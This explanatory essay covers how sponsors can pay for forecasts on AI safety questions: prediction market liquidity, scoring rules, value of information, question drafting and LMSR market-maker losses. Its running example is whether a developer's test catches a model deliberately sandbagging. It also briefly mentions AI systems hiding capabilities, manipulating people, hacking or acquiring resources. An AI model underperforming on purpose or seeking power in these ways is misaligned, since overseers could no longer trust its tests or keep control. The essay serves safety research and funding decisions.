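# Paying for forecasts on AI safety questions that attract no traders

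## Why safety questions go untraded and what a sponsor can buy

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. Traders on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, exchanged $53 billion of contracts in July 2026 (Radde, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Very little of that money went to questions people in AI safety want answered, such as whether a particular test catches what it should or whether a promising technique will keep working. Anyone who wants a forecast on those questions has to pay for it. A person or organization that pays for the information without expecting a trading profit is usually called a sponsor.

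### How a market would price one question

Some AI developers test whether a model is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Suppose people could bet on whether an outside research team will report, by 31 December 2027, that a named developer's sandbagging test failed to flag a model the team had trained to underperform. A safety funder could easily care about the answer, because a likely yes would be a reason to fund better tests and to trust the developer's assurances less. But probably no one would bet on the question for fun.

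An exchange would need rules for resolving the question, or settling it as yes or no, before listing it. It would have to decide who counts as an outside team, whether a blog post counts as a report, and what score counts as failing to flag. Drafting these rules takes more work than newcomers expect. For example, the rules in Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, a record of a market that 499 people traded, list the kinds of legal provision that count and set the deadline to the minute.

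The exchange then offers a Yes contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains that a price of 40 cents stands for a 40% chance. Suppose Yes on the sandbagging question trades at 30 cents, and a researcher who has spent months breaking such tests puts the chance at 45%. Each contract costs the researcher 30 cents and, by that estimate, pays 45 cents on average, so buying makes sense and pushes the price up. Someone who knows that the developer has just repaired the test may sell, pushing the price back down. The resulting price reflects some of what each of them knows.

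On Kalshi and Polymarket, these trades go through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered Yes at 68.3 cents and No at 37.3 cents for a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. The site displayed the midpoint of the two Yes prices, 65.5%. The 5.6-cent gap between them is the spread, which a trader who buys and immediately sells loses in full.

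Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price much. *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, a newsletter post about how broadcasters should report these prices, suggests measuring it by the money on offer within 5 cents of the midpoint on either side, sampled hourly over a day. If there is none, the market is very thin, so a small trade moves the price a long way and the price isn't very informative.

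Thin markets are common even on AI topics that make the news. In early 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander cited a Polymarket price for the chance of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation that year. According to the forum post *PSA*, $59 would have moved that price from 90% to 75%, or $370 after counting the orders on the other side of the book. On a Kalshi market about Anthropic in the same weeks, buy and sell offers were about 40 cents apart, and the quoted odds swung by 20 points or more depending on which side the last trade had hit. One commenter objected that a snapshot of the order book exaggerates the problem, because $500 might briefly push a market on Mars colonization to 85%, but holding it there for more than a few hours would probably take millions. That objection is fair for a market people are watching, but an obscure research question may not have anyone watching it.

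A sponsor can also do without an exchange and pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting their true probability. The simplest is quadratic. Say the sponsor pays

$100 × (1 − (x − p)²),

where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the answer turns out yes and 0 if no. Consider a forecaster who privately believes 20%.

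| Report | Payment if yes | Payment if no | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $81.75 |
| 20% | $36 | $96 | $84 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |

If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected payment is $100 × (1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²). The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. The average of (x − p)² over many questions is the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

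Under this rule, forecasters earn the most on average by reporting what they believe, but they lose little by being slightly off. Someone who believes 20% and reports 25% loses 25 cents on average. A forecaster therefore has little reason to spend a day refining a rough guess unless the sponsor raises the stakes well above $100.

### Why the trades do not come

In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish make the best-known case that the problem is a lack of demand. They divide traders in any market into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who trade to profit from superior analysis, and argue that almost none of them has a reason to use prediction markets.

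Savers stay away because betting is zero-sum. If one trader puts 30 cents on Yes and another puts 70 cents on No, the winner gets the same dollar they put in between them, and the exchange's fees make the total return negative. With a share or a bond, a firm puts the capital to use and pays some of the proceeds back. Traders who lock money in a two-year question also give up what it could have earned elsewhere, about 8% in total at 4% a year. An exchange could pay interest on stakes, but Whitaker and Mazlish point out that this would only make the bet as good as an ordinary savings product.

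Gamblers will accept a losing bet if it is exciting, and excitement seems to need a quick result and a crowd of fans. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the volume came in the last week before the vote. A question about sandbagging tests that resolves at the end of 2027 has no fans and won't give gamblers a quick result.

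That leaves the sharps, who would have only each other to trade against. The argument that they won't trade borrows from the no-trade theorem in financial economics. Suppose only a handful of evaluation researchers are interested in the sandbagging question, and one offers to sell Yes at 30 cents. The others conclude that the seller probably knows something, and decline. If every trader is rational, and they all know this about one another, no trade happens at any price. This is an unrealistic limit case, as Whitaker and Mazlish say, but a market gets closer to it as casual traders leave.

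Traders also have little to gain. In their example, a contract trades at 50 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 60, and $100 of buying moves the price to 60. If the price rises evenly along the way, the expected profit is about $9, which is too little to justify reading three technical papers.

The best objection to this argument is that some zero-sum markets thrive. *Response to "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* (2024), a newsletter reply, cites weather derivatives and contracts on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. Both are zero-sum, and according to the reply, professionals trade them with each other. The VIX contracts took five or six years after listing to draw substantial volume, so a market may lack traders today only because it is new.

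But a fund that could lose money in a volatile market, or a farmer who could lose a crop to drought, will pay to shed that risk, which gives the other side a reason to trade. It is hard to name anyone whose losses track the failure of a sandbagging test. A developer's investors come closest, but they would want to hedge the value of the company. The reply's example of a market that somebody had to start is American crop insurance, which had a sponsor in the Department of Agriculture, which set it up and still supports it.

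People can benefit from a good forecast without trading. A market price is a public good, because one person's use of it doesn't reduce its usefulness to others, and it is very hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Whitaker and Mazlish note that even if an exchange charged for access to its prices, subscribers could pass them on. So each interested funder, lab or ministry has a reason to wait for another to pay.

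Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that subsidies will solve the problem. The sponsor of a subsidized market has to pay a crowd of traders, while a sponsor who hires a team pays only that team. The team also explains its reasoning and can answer follow-up questions, and few decisions depend on whether the answer is 60% or 63%. Whitaker and Mazlish's cost argument seems right to methodical buyers and is a reason to consider hiring a team first. Free riding matters less to a safety funder, who normally wants other people to read the estimate.

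### The case that the law is the obstacle

Advocates of prediction markets have more often blamed regulation. Bell (2002), in *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future*, found that US law did not clearly approve of markets in science claims, that such markets fitted no existing legal category, and that no court had ruled on them. Brookings' later commentary, *When gambling is good*, added that it was costly to comply with rules written for high-volume commercial futures, and gave this as the reason Intrade, then the leading commercial prediction market, operated offshore. Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues (2008), in *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, called for an end to unnecessary government restrictions.

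Robin Hanson, the economist behind much of the theory, still makes this argument. In *On Prediction Market Regulation*, a 2026 comment to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), he asks it to approve such markets by default and restrict them only on clear evidence of harm. He also says that for decades US regulators accepted only one justification for a market, that it transferred and reduced risk. If so, the two explanations overlap more than their supporters acknowledge, because a question with no hedgers would also have struggled to win regulatory approval.

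Whitaker and Mazlish answered that most contracts were already legal in the United States by 2024, and that Britain, where betting on elections and much else is lawful, had produced few markets outside sport. The two years since have supplied a better test. In May 2024 election contracts were still off limits on Kalshi. By that October and November politics made up 90% of its trading, according to Pew Research Center, and sports contracts came afterwards. Combined monthly volume on the two exchanges went from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to the $53 billion of July 2026. (In its May 2026 analysis Pew counted every contract at its $1 face value, so figures like these overstate the cash at stake.)

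Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to expand dramatically, even with every legal hurdle gone. They were wrong about the growth but right about who would trade. Most of the new money comes from gamblers, and it has gone to the markets gamblers like. Alexander had once predicted that high-volume, lightly regulated markets would revolutionize society. In January 2026, he wrote in *Mantic Monday* that he did not feel revolutionized, even though such markets now existed.

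### What people trade instead

Kalshi's market on the 2026 World Cup final alone drew roughly $1.9 billion in trading, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026). All of the year's US elections, including the midterms, drew $2.7 billion across Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (2026) reports that parlays, bets that pay only if several things all come true, accounted for about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion traded on Kalshi in the third quarter.

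Dan Schwarz's article in the magazine Asterisk (2026) is the most careful attempt to find what useful trading is left. Schwarz is a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has a stake in the answer. He puts sports at roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80% of Polymarket's. Pew's figure for sports on Kalshi is lower, at 80%, but it is an average over a period that began before Kalshi offered sports markets.

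Schwarz then took some 194,000 markets, mostly from January 2024 to early March 2026, and removed the categories he thought could never be useful, which left 13,500. Sorting those by what a reader might learn from them left 6,797. Trading in these potentially useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has since fallen to about $466 million, while trading in the median market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. The categories are his own judgement, and another analyst would draw them differently. Still, the exchanges grew enormously over this period, and trading in the potentially useful markets did not grow with them.

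Schwarz's most instructive case for a sponsor is Kalshi's COVID-19 markets. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it listed weekly questions on case numbers and vaccination, much as academics had recommended. Trading averaged $8,000 per question. One question, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved yes. No hospital system or public health agency used the prices. The questions were well formed and covered the biggest story in the world, but Schwarz considers the trading too light to be credible.

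Schwarz counts $25 million in volume across dozens of AI markets. Most are bets on which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi settles its weekly version by Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Schwarz's total looks low, and his filters probably dropped a good deal, because Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists $29.0 million for that month's market alone. A larger total would not make the question more useful. The January rules, for example, broke ties for first place by alphabetical order of company name.

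Dramatic safety news does attract bets. In October 2026, Polymarket traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). That question was about a famous company and had a deadline three weeks away, whereas the sandbagging question relies on a technical definition and has a deadline over a year away. A sponsor who wants the sandbagging question on a large exchange also has to persuade the exchange to list it. Of the well-known market sites, only Manifold, which uses play money, lets users write their own questions.

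### Four things a sponsor can buy

For the sandbagging question, the money could go to any of these:

- A subsidized market maker, which is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. On average it loses to people who know more than the current price reflects, and the sponsor covers the loss. In effect the sponsor stands in for the missing gamblers. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a widely used design, fixes the largest possible loss in advance.
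- Liquidity rewards on a public exchange. The sponsor pays traders to keep offers standing in the order book near the current price, so that an informed trader who does arrive finds somebody to trade with.
- A panel, either of experts in the subject or of superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The sponsor pays them a fee, a scoring-rule reward or both, and can ask for their reasons.
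- Forecasts from AI systems that research a question and return a probability. Schwarz says that his company's forecasters, running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, beat most human traders on a play-money market in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

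## Deciding which questions to fund and how much an answer is worth

A sponsor shouldn't pay more for any of these than the answer is worth. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines the expected value of information as the benefit someone can expect from knowing an uncertain quantity better. For a person making a decision, the benefit is a lower chance of choosing wrongly. A study is worth paying for if this benefit is greater than the study's cost.

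### The most an answer can be worth

Suppose a company plans to use an AI model for sensitive work and worries that the developer's sandbagging test has missed a dangerous ability. The company can pay $500,000 to have people review everything the model does. If the test has missed something, the review will prevent $2 million of harm.

The company puts the chance of this at 20%. The review would then prevent $400,000 of harm on average, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth buying. It would be worth buying if the chance were above 25%, which is the review's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Meteorologists have used this cost-loss rule to value weather warnings since the 1960s, according to *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025).

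Now suppose that some research has a 1 in 4 chance of moving the estimate to 50%, and a 3 in 4 chance of moving it to 10%. (These have to average 20%. Otherwise the company should already have changed its estimate.)

| Estimate after the research | Chance | Harm the review would prevent, on average | Best choice | Gain from having done the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 | $1,000,000 | Buy the review | $500,000 |
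| 10% | 3 in 4 | $200,000 | Don't buy it | $0 |

The research is worth a quarter of $500,000, or $125,000. If the estimate falls to 10%, the company does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing.

Other research might only be able to move the estimate to 22% or 18%. Both are below 25%, so the company would skip the review either way, and this research would be worth nothing to it, even if done carefully.

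It also helps to calculate what an answer would be worth if it were certain to be correct. The company has a 1 in 5 chance of learning that it needs the review, which would leave it $1.5 million better off, so certainty is worth $300,000. This calculation doesn't require guessing what the research might find. If a forecasting firm quotes more than $300,000, the company can turn it down without further calculation.

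These figures assume that the review works. If it prevented only half the harm, the company would need a probability above 50% to justify buying it, and the $125,000 research would be worth nothing. The company might then do better to commission forecasts of how much harm will occur with the review and without it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional questions like these in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. They argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because someone who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance.

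An answer is worth more if more people can use it. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision affects, now and in future. If ten companies face the same choice with the same numbers, a safety funder could justify spending up to $1.25 million on the research. But the funder should count only companies that would change their plans.

Averages can also understate the value of a warning to someone who mainly fears a disaster. Stephenson gives an example where a hazard such as a freeze strikes one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest with false alarms on 8% of the days without a freeze, but keeping unusually large losses as small as possible meant accepting false alarms on 23% of those days. A sponsor who mainly fears a disaster should therefore act at a lower probability than under the cost-loss rule. If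 the company's threshold were 21%, even research that could only move the forecast to 22% or 18% would be worth something.

All this sets an upper limit on spending. The payment also has to cover what the research costs the forecasters, which sets a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the sponsor should drop the question.

### Where the missing information is

To guess how far research could move an estimate, a sponsor needs to know who has the missing information or could get it. In *Issues In Information Market Design*, Hanson describes the task as getting people to collect information and to reveal what they know. The two require different amounts of money, and on some questions no amount will achieve either.

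Sometimes people already have the information, but nobody has combined it. For example, four research teams might each have tried to fool the developer's sandbagging test, and two might have succeeded, but no team published its results. A payment gives them a reason to reveal what they found, and it can be fairly small because they have already done the work. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's notes on a 2014 conversation with Hanson, a prediction market might not add much in an organization that already pools its information well. If the four teams meet every week, the sponsor should probably ask them directly.

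For other questions, nobody knows the answer yet, but somebody could find it. If no one has tried to fool the test, a team could train a model to underperform and see whether the test flags it. This takes skilled people and computing time, so the payment has to be larger. *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (Hanson, 1993) proposed subsidizing an automated market maker for this purpose. Hanson's example is a patron who wants to know how far sea levels will rise under given greenhouse gas emissions. The patron can pay for the answer without knowing who should study the question or which methods to use.

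The sponsor can also make the work cheaper, for instance by arranging access to the test. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), a theoretical paper, finds that as information becomes cheaper to acquire, more markets succeed in aggregating it.

There are also questions that nobody can make progress on yet. For example, whether sandbagging tests will work on models built in 2040 depends on training methods that no one has invented. A bigger reward would persuade forecasters to spend longer on the question, but there would be no useful evidence for them to find. Long-range forecasts about AI have often had this problem. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

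One possible reply, from Hanson's 1993 paper, is that a patron who offers a prize doesn't need to know when a subject is ripe for investigation, because the offer can stand until someone can win it. That policy is reasonable for a funder with no deadline, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide about the review by March.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that judges draft questions, and the first criterion is whether more research should lead to a different forecast. A coin toss fails this test, and a question about the price of Bitcoin does only a little better, because a forecaster can work out a probability from option prices but further effort changes little after that. To find out whether work would help on a question, a sponsor could simply ask two or three specialists what they would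 do with a paid week and how far they think it might move their estimate. Their answers also supply the numbers for the value calculation.

### Asking about something nearer

If nobody can make progress on the question a sponsor cares about, forecasters may still be able to predict an earlier event that would change the estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such events for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

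It is hard to attach a price to a decision that far-reaching, so researchers measure how much uncertainty an answer would remove. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write this as

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀).

Here p is the current estimate for the distant question, q is the chance that the nearer question resolves yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates for the distant question after the nearer one resolves yes and no, respectively. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

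By this measure, the research worth $125,000 to the company removes 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Other research might have a 1 in 6 chance of moving the estimate to 0% and a 5 in 6 chance of moving it to 24%. This would remove 0.06 bits, half as much, but would be worth nothing to the company because 24% is still below its threshold. So bits are useful for comparing questions before anyone has a definite decision to make, but a sponsor who can calculate an answer's value in dollars should use that instead.

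McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimate of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative interview question was about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Learning its answer would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

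The sample was only eight people, and they made some of these judgements in a minute or less. They were also predicting how they would change their minds, which people may be bad at. But a ninefold difference is large, and it fits the trading figures from Kalshi and Polymarket. The questions that attract many traders are seldom ones a funder would learn much from. The experts also found questions about alignment (whether an AI system's aims are the ones its developers intended) more informative than the superforecasters did. A sponsor should therefore ask the people whose decisions it hopes to inform.

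The interviews were laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions from each. Language models might do some of this work. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose nearer-term questions for 293 Polymarket questions, then measured how much the market price moved when each proposed question resolved. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Developers have released stronger models since, but for now a sponsor should probably treat a model's list as suggestions for a specialist to choose from.

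### Writing the question

A question that people can be paid on needs an event that someone can observe by a stated date, a named source for the answer, and a person or body that everyone accepts to settle disputes. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers imagine cases in which a question would resolve yes even though the feared event had not happened, or no even though it had. The writers also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, since people would learn little from such a question.

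The instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* warn about events that may happen without anyone publicly reporting them before the resolution date. This is a common problem in AI safety, where developers hold much of the evidence.

Often no one can observe the real concern, so the question has to use a proxy. To ask about AI systems seeking power, McCaslin and colleagues' question writers asked whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it did things such as acquiring significant resources, manipulating people or hacking. That is far easier to settle than whether an AI is seeking power. But the question would resolve "no" if a developer shut such a system down for $5 million or less, or if the system was so successful that nobody tried to stop it.

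Take the worry that AI models may be hiding what they can do, so that nobody can trust their safety tests. A sponsor could turn it into any of these:

1. *Will an outside team report by the end of 2027 that the developer's test missed a model trained to underperform?* This is the sandbagging question as before, but now with a source, the team's report, and a researcher with no ties to either side to decide whether it counts. The weakness is that somebody has to try, and then publish. A no could mean that the test is good or that nobody looked.
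2. *If a team hired by the sponsor trains ten models to underperform, will the developer's test flag at least eight of them by 1 October 2027?* The source is the team's published log, and an auditor accepted by the sponsor and the developer checks it. This no longer relies on volunteers, but it costs more and needs the developer's cooperation. Models that someone has trained to underperform may also be easier to catch than a model that learned to do it without anyone intending it.
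3. *Will the developer report, in a safety document published by 31 December 2027, that it found one of its own models sandbagging?* Anyone can check this cheaply, and an outside reader can settle doubtful wording. But a yes could mean that the models have become less trustworthy or that the test has improved, and a developer with a useless test would have nothing to report.

For the company deciding about the review, the experiment with ten models is the best of these, because it measures how often the test misses something. The developer's own report is the worst, because the company wouldn't know whether a yes should raise or lower its estimate.

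Benchmark scores go out of date quickly, though they are tempting proxies because they are public and numerical. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test no longer separated them well. Developers can also tune a model to score well. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the Arena leaderboard was optimized for conversation and differed substantially from the version it released. A question about a benchmark should therefore name the exact model version and who will run the test, and preferably use problems that developers haven't seen.

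### Whether better forecasts help

Some people have replied to proposals for AI forecasting markets with a more basic objection, that better forecasts need not lead to better outcomes. A forecast helps whoever acts on it, and it may help a company trying to beat its rivals more than anyone trying to make AI safe. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, and so may speed up the progress they predict.

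In the forum post *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement, which also supports much AI safety work, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The writer sees little sign that the money has led to demonstrably better decisions, and thinks funders started with a tool and then looked for problems it could solve. If forecasting were very useful, the writer argues, most of the money would have gone to forecasting teams or to subsidies for important questions, but it went to platforms and software.

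The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed important decisions, but that confidentiality kept it from sharing most of the details. In one case it could discuss, forecasts that most existing AI benchmarks would soon be too easy partly inspired Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to call for proposals for better ones. The forecasts therefore influenced a funder's decision, though this doesn't show that the decision made anyone safer.

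The best answer to both objections is to pay for a forecast only when a particular person has a decision to make and has written down beforehand what they will do at different probabilities. The company with the 25% threshold began with a problem and can say exactly what a forecast would change. This answers the complaint about tools in search of problems, but only partly answers the worry about who benefits, since anyone can act on a published forecast. A sponsor should consider who else would use the answer and subtract the harm they might do from its value. An estimate of how often a sandbagging test fails would mostly help people who rely on the test, but an estimate of how soon a rival lab will reach some capability might mostly encourage a race. A sponsor could reasonably buy the second estimate privately from a panel, or not buy it at all.

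## How a scoring-rule market maker works and what it can lose

A scoring rule works well with one forecaster. If a sponsor uses the quadratic rule to pay ten people, it has to pay all of them and still ends up with ten different probabilities. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, reviewed research on combining such estimates into one and found the results mostly discouraging. An ordinary market produces a single probability, but not if only one person knows anything about the question. Hanson designed the market scoring rule to work with either one forecaster or many, and its logarithmic version, the LMSR, is now the standard.

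### Sharing one scoring rule

Suppose the sponsor displays an estimate and lets anyone replace it at any time. Whoever replaces it receives the scoring-rule payment for the new estimate and pays what the rule awards the previous one, so they profit only if their estimate scores better than the one it replaced.

The logarithmic rule awards b ln r, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, and b sets the size of the payments. Someone who changes that probability from r_old to r_new therefore earns

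b ln(r_new) − b ln(r_old) = b ln(r_new / r_old).

Suppose the sponsor opens the sandbagging question at 50% with b = $100. A researcher who has been breaking such tests raises the estimate to 80%. Later, an engineer who knows about a recent repair lowers it to 70%.

| | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher earns (50% to 80%) | $47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Engineer earns (80% to 70%) | −$13.35 | $40.55 |
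| Sponsor pays in total | $33.65 | −$51.08 |

In total, the sponsor pays exactly what it would have paid one person for moving the estimate from 50% to 70%. The intermediate estimate of 80% cancels out, and all the intermediate estimates would still cancel if a hundred people had traded. If the answer is no, the sponsor makes $51.08, because the final estimate is further from the truth than the starting one.

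### Selling contracts by the same rule

Most traders would rather buy contracts than submit reports. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show how to convert the shared scoring rule into a program that sells contracts paying $1. The program keeps track of q_i, the number of contracts it has sold on each outcome i, and calculates

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

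A trade that changes the quantities from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises as the program sells more of it:

p_i = e^(q_i/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

These prices always add up to 1, so traders can read them as probabilities.

Before the researcher makes the same trade as before, both quantities are zero and C is 100 ln 2, or $69.31. The Yes price reaches 80% when e^(q/100) is 4, so the researcher must buy 100 ln 4 = 138.63 contracts. This raises C to 100 ln 5, or $160.94, and the researcher pays the difference, $91.63. The average is about 66 cents per contract because the price rises from 50 to 80 cents during the purchase. If the answer is yes, the contracts pay $138.63 and the researcher makes $47.00. If it is no, the researcher loses the $91.63. These results match the table, but here the researcher pays the largest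 possible loss in advance, so the sponsor never has to collect a debt.

### The most a sponsor can lose

Taking the logarithm of the price formula and multiplying by b gives

b ln p_i = q_i − C(q).

If outcome i happens, the sponsor pays out $1 for each contract sold on it, which is the rise in q_i since the market opened. It has taken in the rise in C(q). Its loss is therefore the rise in q_i − C(q), and by the formula above this is

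loss = b ln(final price of i / opening price of i).

A price can't go above 1, so the loss can't exceed b ln(1/p), where p is the opening price of the outcome that happened. If the market opens with n outcomes at equal prices, each starts at 1/n and the limit is b ln n.

With b = $100, a yes/no question opened at 50% can cost the sponsor at most $69.31, and a question with ten equally priced outcomes at most $230.26. If the sponsor opens a question at 5% and the answer is yes, the limit is $299.57. The sponsor never quite reaches these limits because, as *Evidence Markets* (2026) points out, someone would have to buy an unlimited number of contracts to push a price all the way to certainty.

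*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that a sponsor minimizes its expected payment by opening a question at its own estimate. Opening every question at 50% to appear neutral wastes money. If the sponsor privately thinks the probability is 20%, the first visitor who agrees can move the price there and expect to make $19.27 for information the sponsor already had. When the sponsor opens at its own estimate, the most it can expect to pay is b times the entropy of the opening prices (calculated with natural logarithms). Opening at 20% instead of 50% raises the worst-case loss to $160.94, but if 20% is right, it lowers the most the sponsor can expect to pay from $69.31 to $50.04.

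### What a trader expects to earn

If the researcher's 80% is right, the expected profit is 0.8 × $47.00 − 0.2 × $91.63 = $19.27. This is b times a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖r) = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/rₙ).

Here p is the trader's belief and r is the set of prices before the trade. The divergence is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. For the researcher it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.1927, and multiplying by $100 gives the $19.27. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) describe this as a well-known property of the LMSR in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) show in *LOPMM* that if the closing prices are right, the sponsor's average loss is likewise b times the divergence of the closing prices from the opening ones.

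The researcher expects to earn the most by stopping at 80 cents, because each contract bought below that price has an expected profit and each one bought above it has an expected loss. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), this requires a trader who cares only about average winnings and thinks only about the current trade. Someone who plans to trade again might first push the price the wrong way, hoping that others will follow, and then bet against them. Hanson recognizes this temptation but cites theory suggesting that repeated scoring should eventually bring people to a common estimate.

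Large corrections pay far better than small ones. Moving the price from 50% to 55% earns an expected 50 cents if 55% is right, while moving it six times as far, to 80%, earns almost 40 times as much if 80% is right. This suits a sponsor who would act differently only if the estimate changed a lot. But a researcher who spends a week on the question and concludes that 50% was right earns nothing, even if the sponsor is glad to know it. People will do the work only if the reward, averaged over everything they might find, covers their time, and this is the main consideration in choosing b.

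### Why one trader is enough

The sandbagging market described earlier failed because each evaluation researcher suspected that anyone offering a trade knew something they didn't. With an LMSR, the researchers can trade with the market maker instead of each other. Chen and Pennock explain that if the market maker expects to lose money on average, the traders as a group expect to gain, so the no-trade theorem no longer applies. They also point out that posting an offer in a thin market reveals information for little likely benefit. An LMSR trader can trade immediately at a price the program has already quoted, without posting an offer.

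If only one person trades, the LMSR pays that person by a scoring rule. A second person who arrives six months later can respond to the first person's forecast, even though the two were never online together.

A busy market doesn't need a subsidized market maker. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a subsidized market maker is worth its cost while there are few traders, but that once enough arrive, they can quote prices to each other. Most AI safety questions have far too few traders for that.

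### Related questions

Sponsors often want to know how one answer depends on another, for instance how likely the test is to miss something if the developer repairs it by June, and how likely if the developer doesn't. Two separate yes/no markets with b = $100 could cost a sponsor up to $138.63 in total. A single LMSR covering all four combinations of answers has the same maximum loss (100 ln 4 = $138.63) and also lets traders bet on the conditional questions.

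A trader in the combined market might think a repair would help a lot but not know whether the developer will make one. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader can bet on what would follow from a repair without changing the market's probability of the repair. Hanson proved that no other scoring rule has this property when there are three or more outcomes, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic rule to the quadratic one here.

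Prices in a combined market are hard to compute because each extra yes/no question doubles the number of combinations. Hanson's exact method can handle about a dozen questions, but not thirty. A sponsor could instead run a separate market for each combination of interest, but would then pay for the same information several times. Moshrefi and colleagues replayed Kalshi bets on 83 basketball games through separate LMSRs, which lost $174,050. Their own design, which passes information from simple bets to the combinations containing them, made $31. For two or three linked safety questions, the plain combined market is enough.

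### Small b or large b

The sponsor has to choose b before trading starts, and both extremes cause problems.

| b | Worst-case loss | Price after someone spends $20 on Yes at 50% | Where a cautious trader who believes 80% stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.93 | 93.2% | 77.9% |
| $100 | $69.31 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| $1,000 | $693.15 | 51.0% | 53.1% |

With b = $10, someone acting on a hunch can push the price above 90% with $20. With b = $1,000, $20 hardly moves the price, so a well-informed trader who is unwilling to risk much also has little effect.

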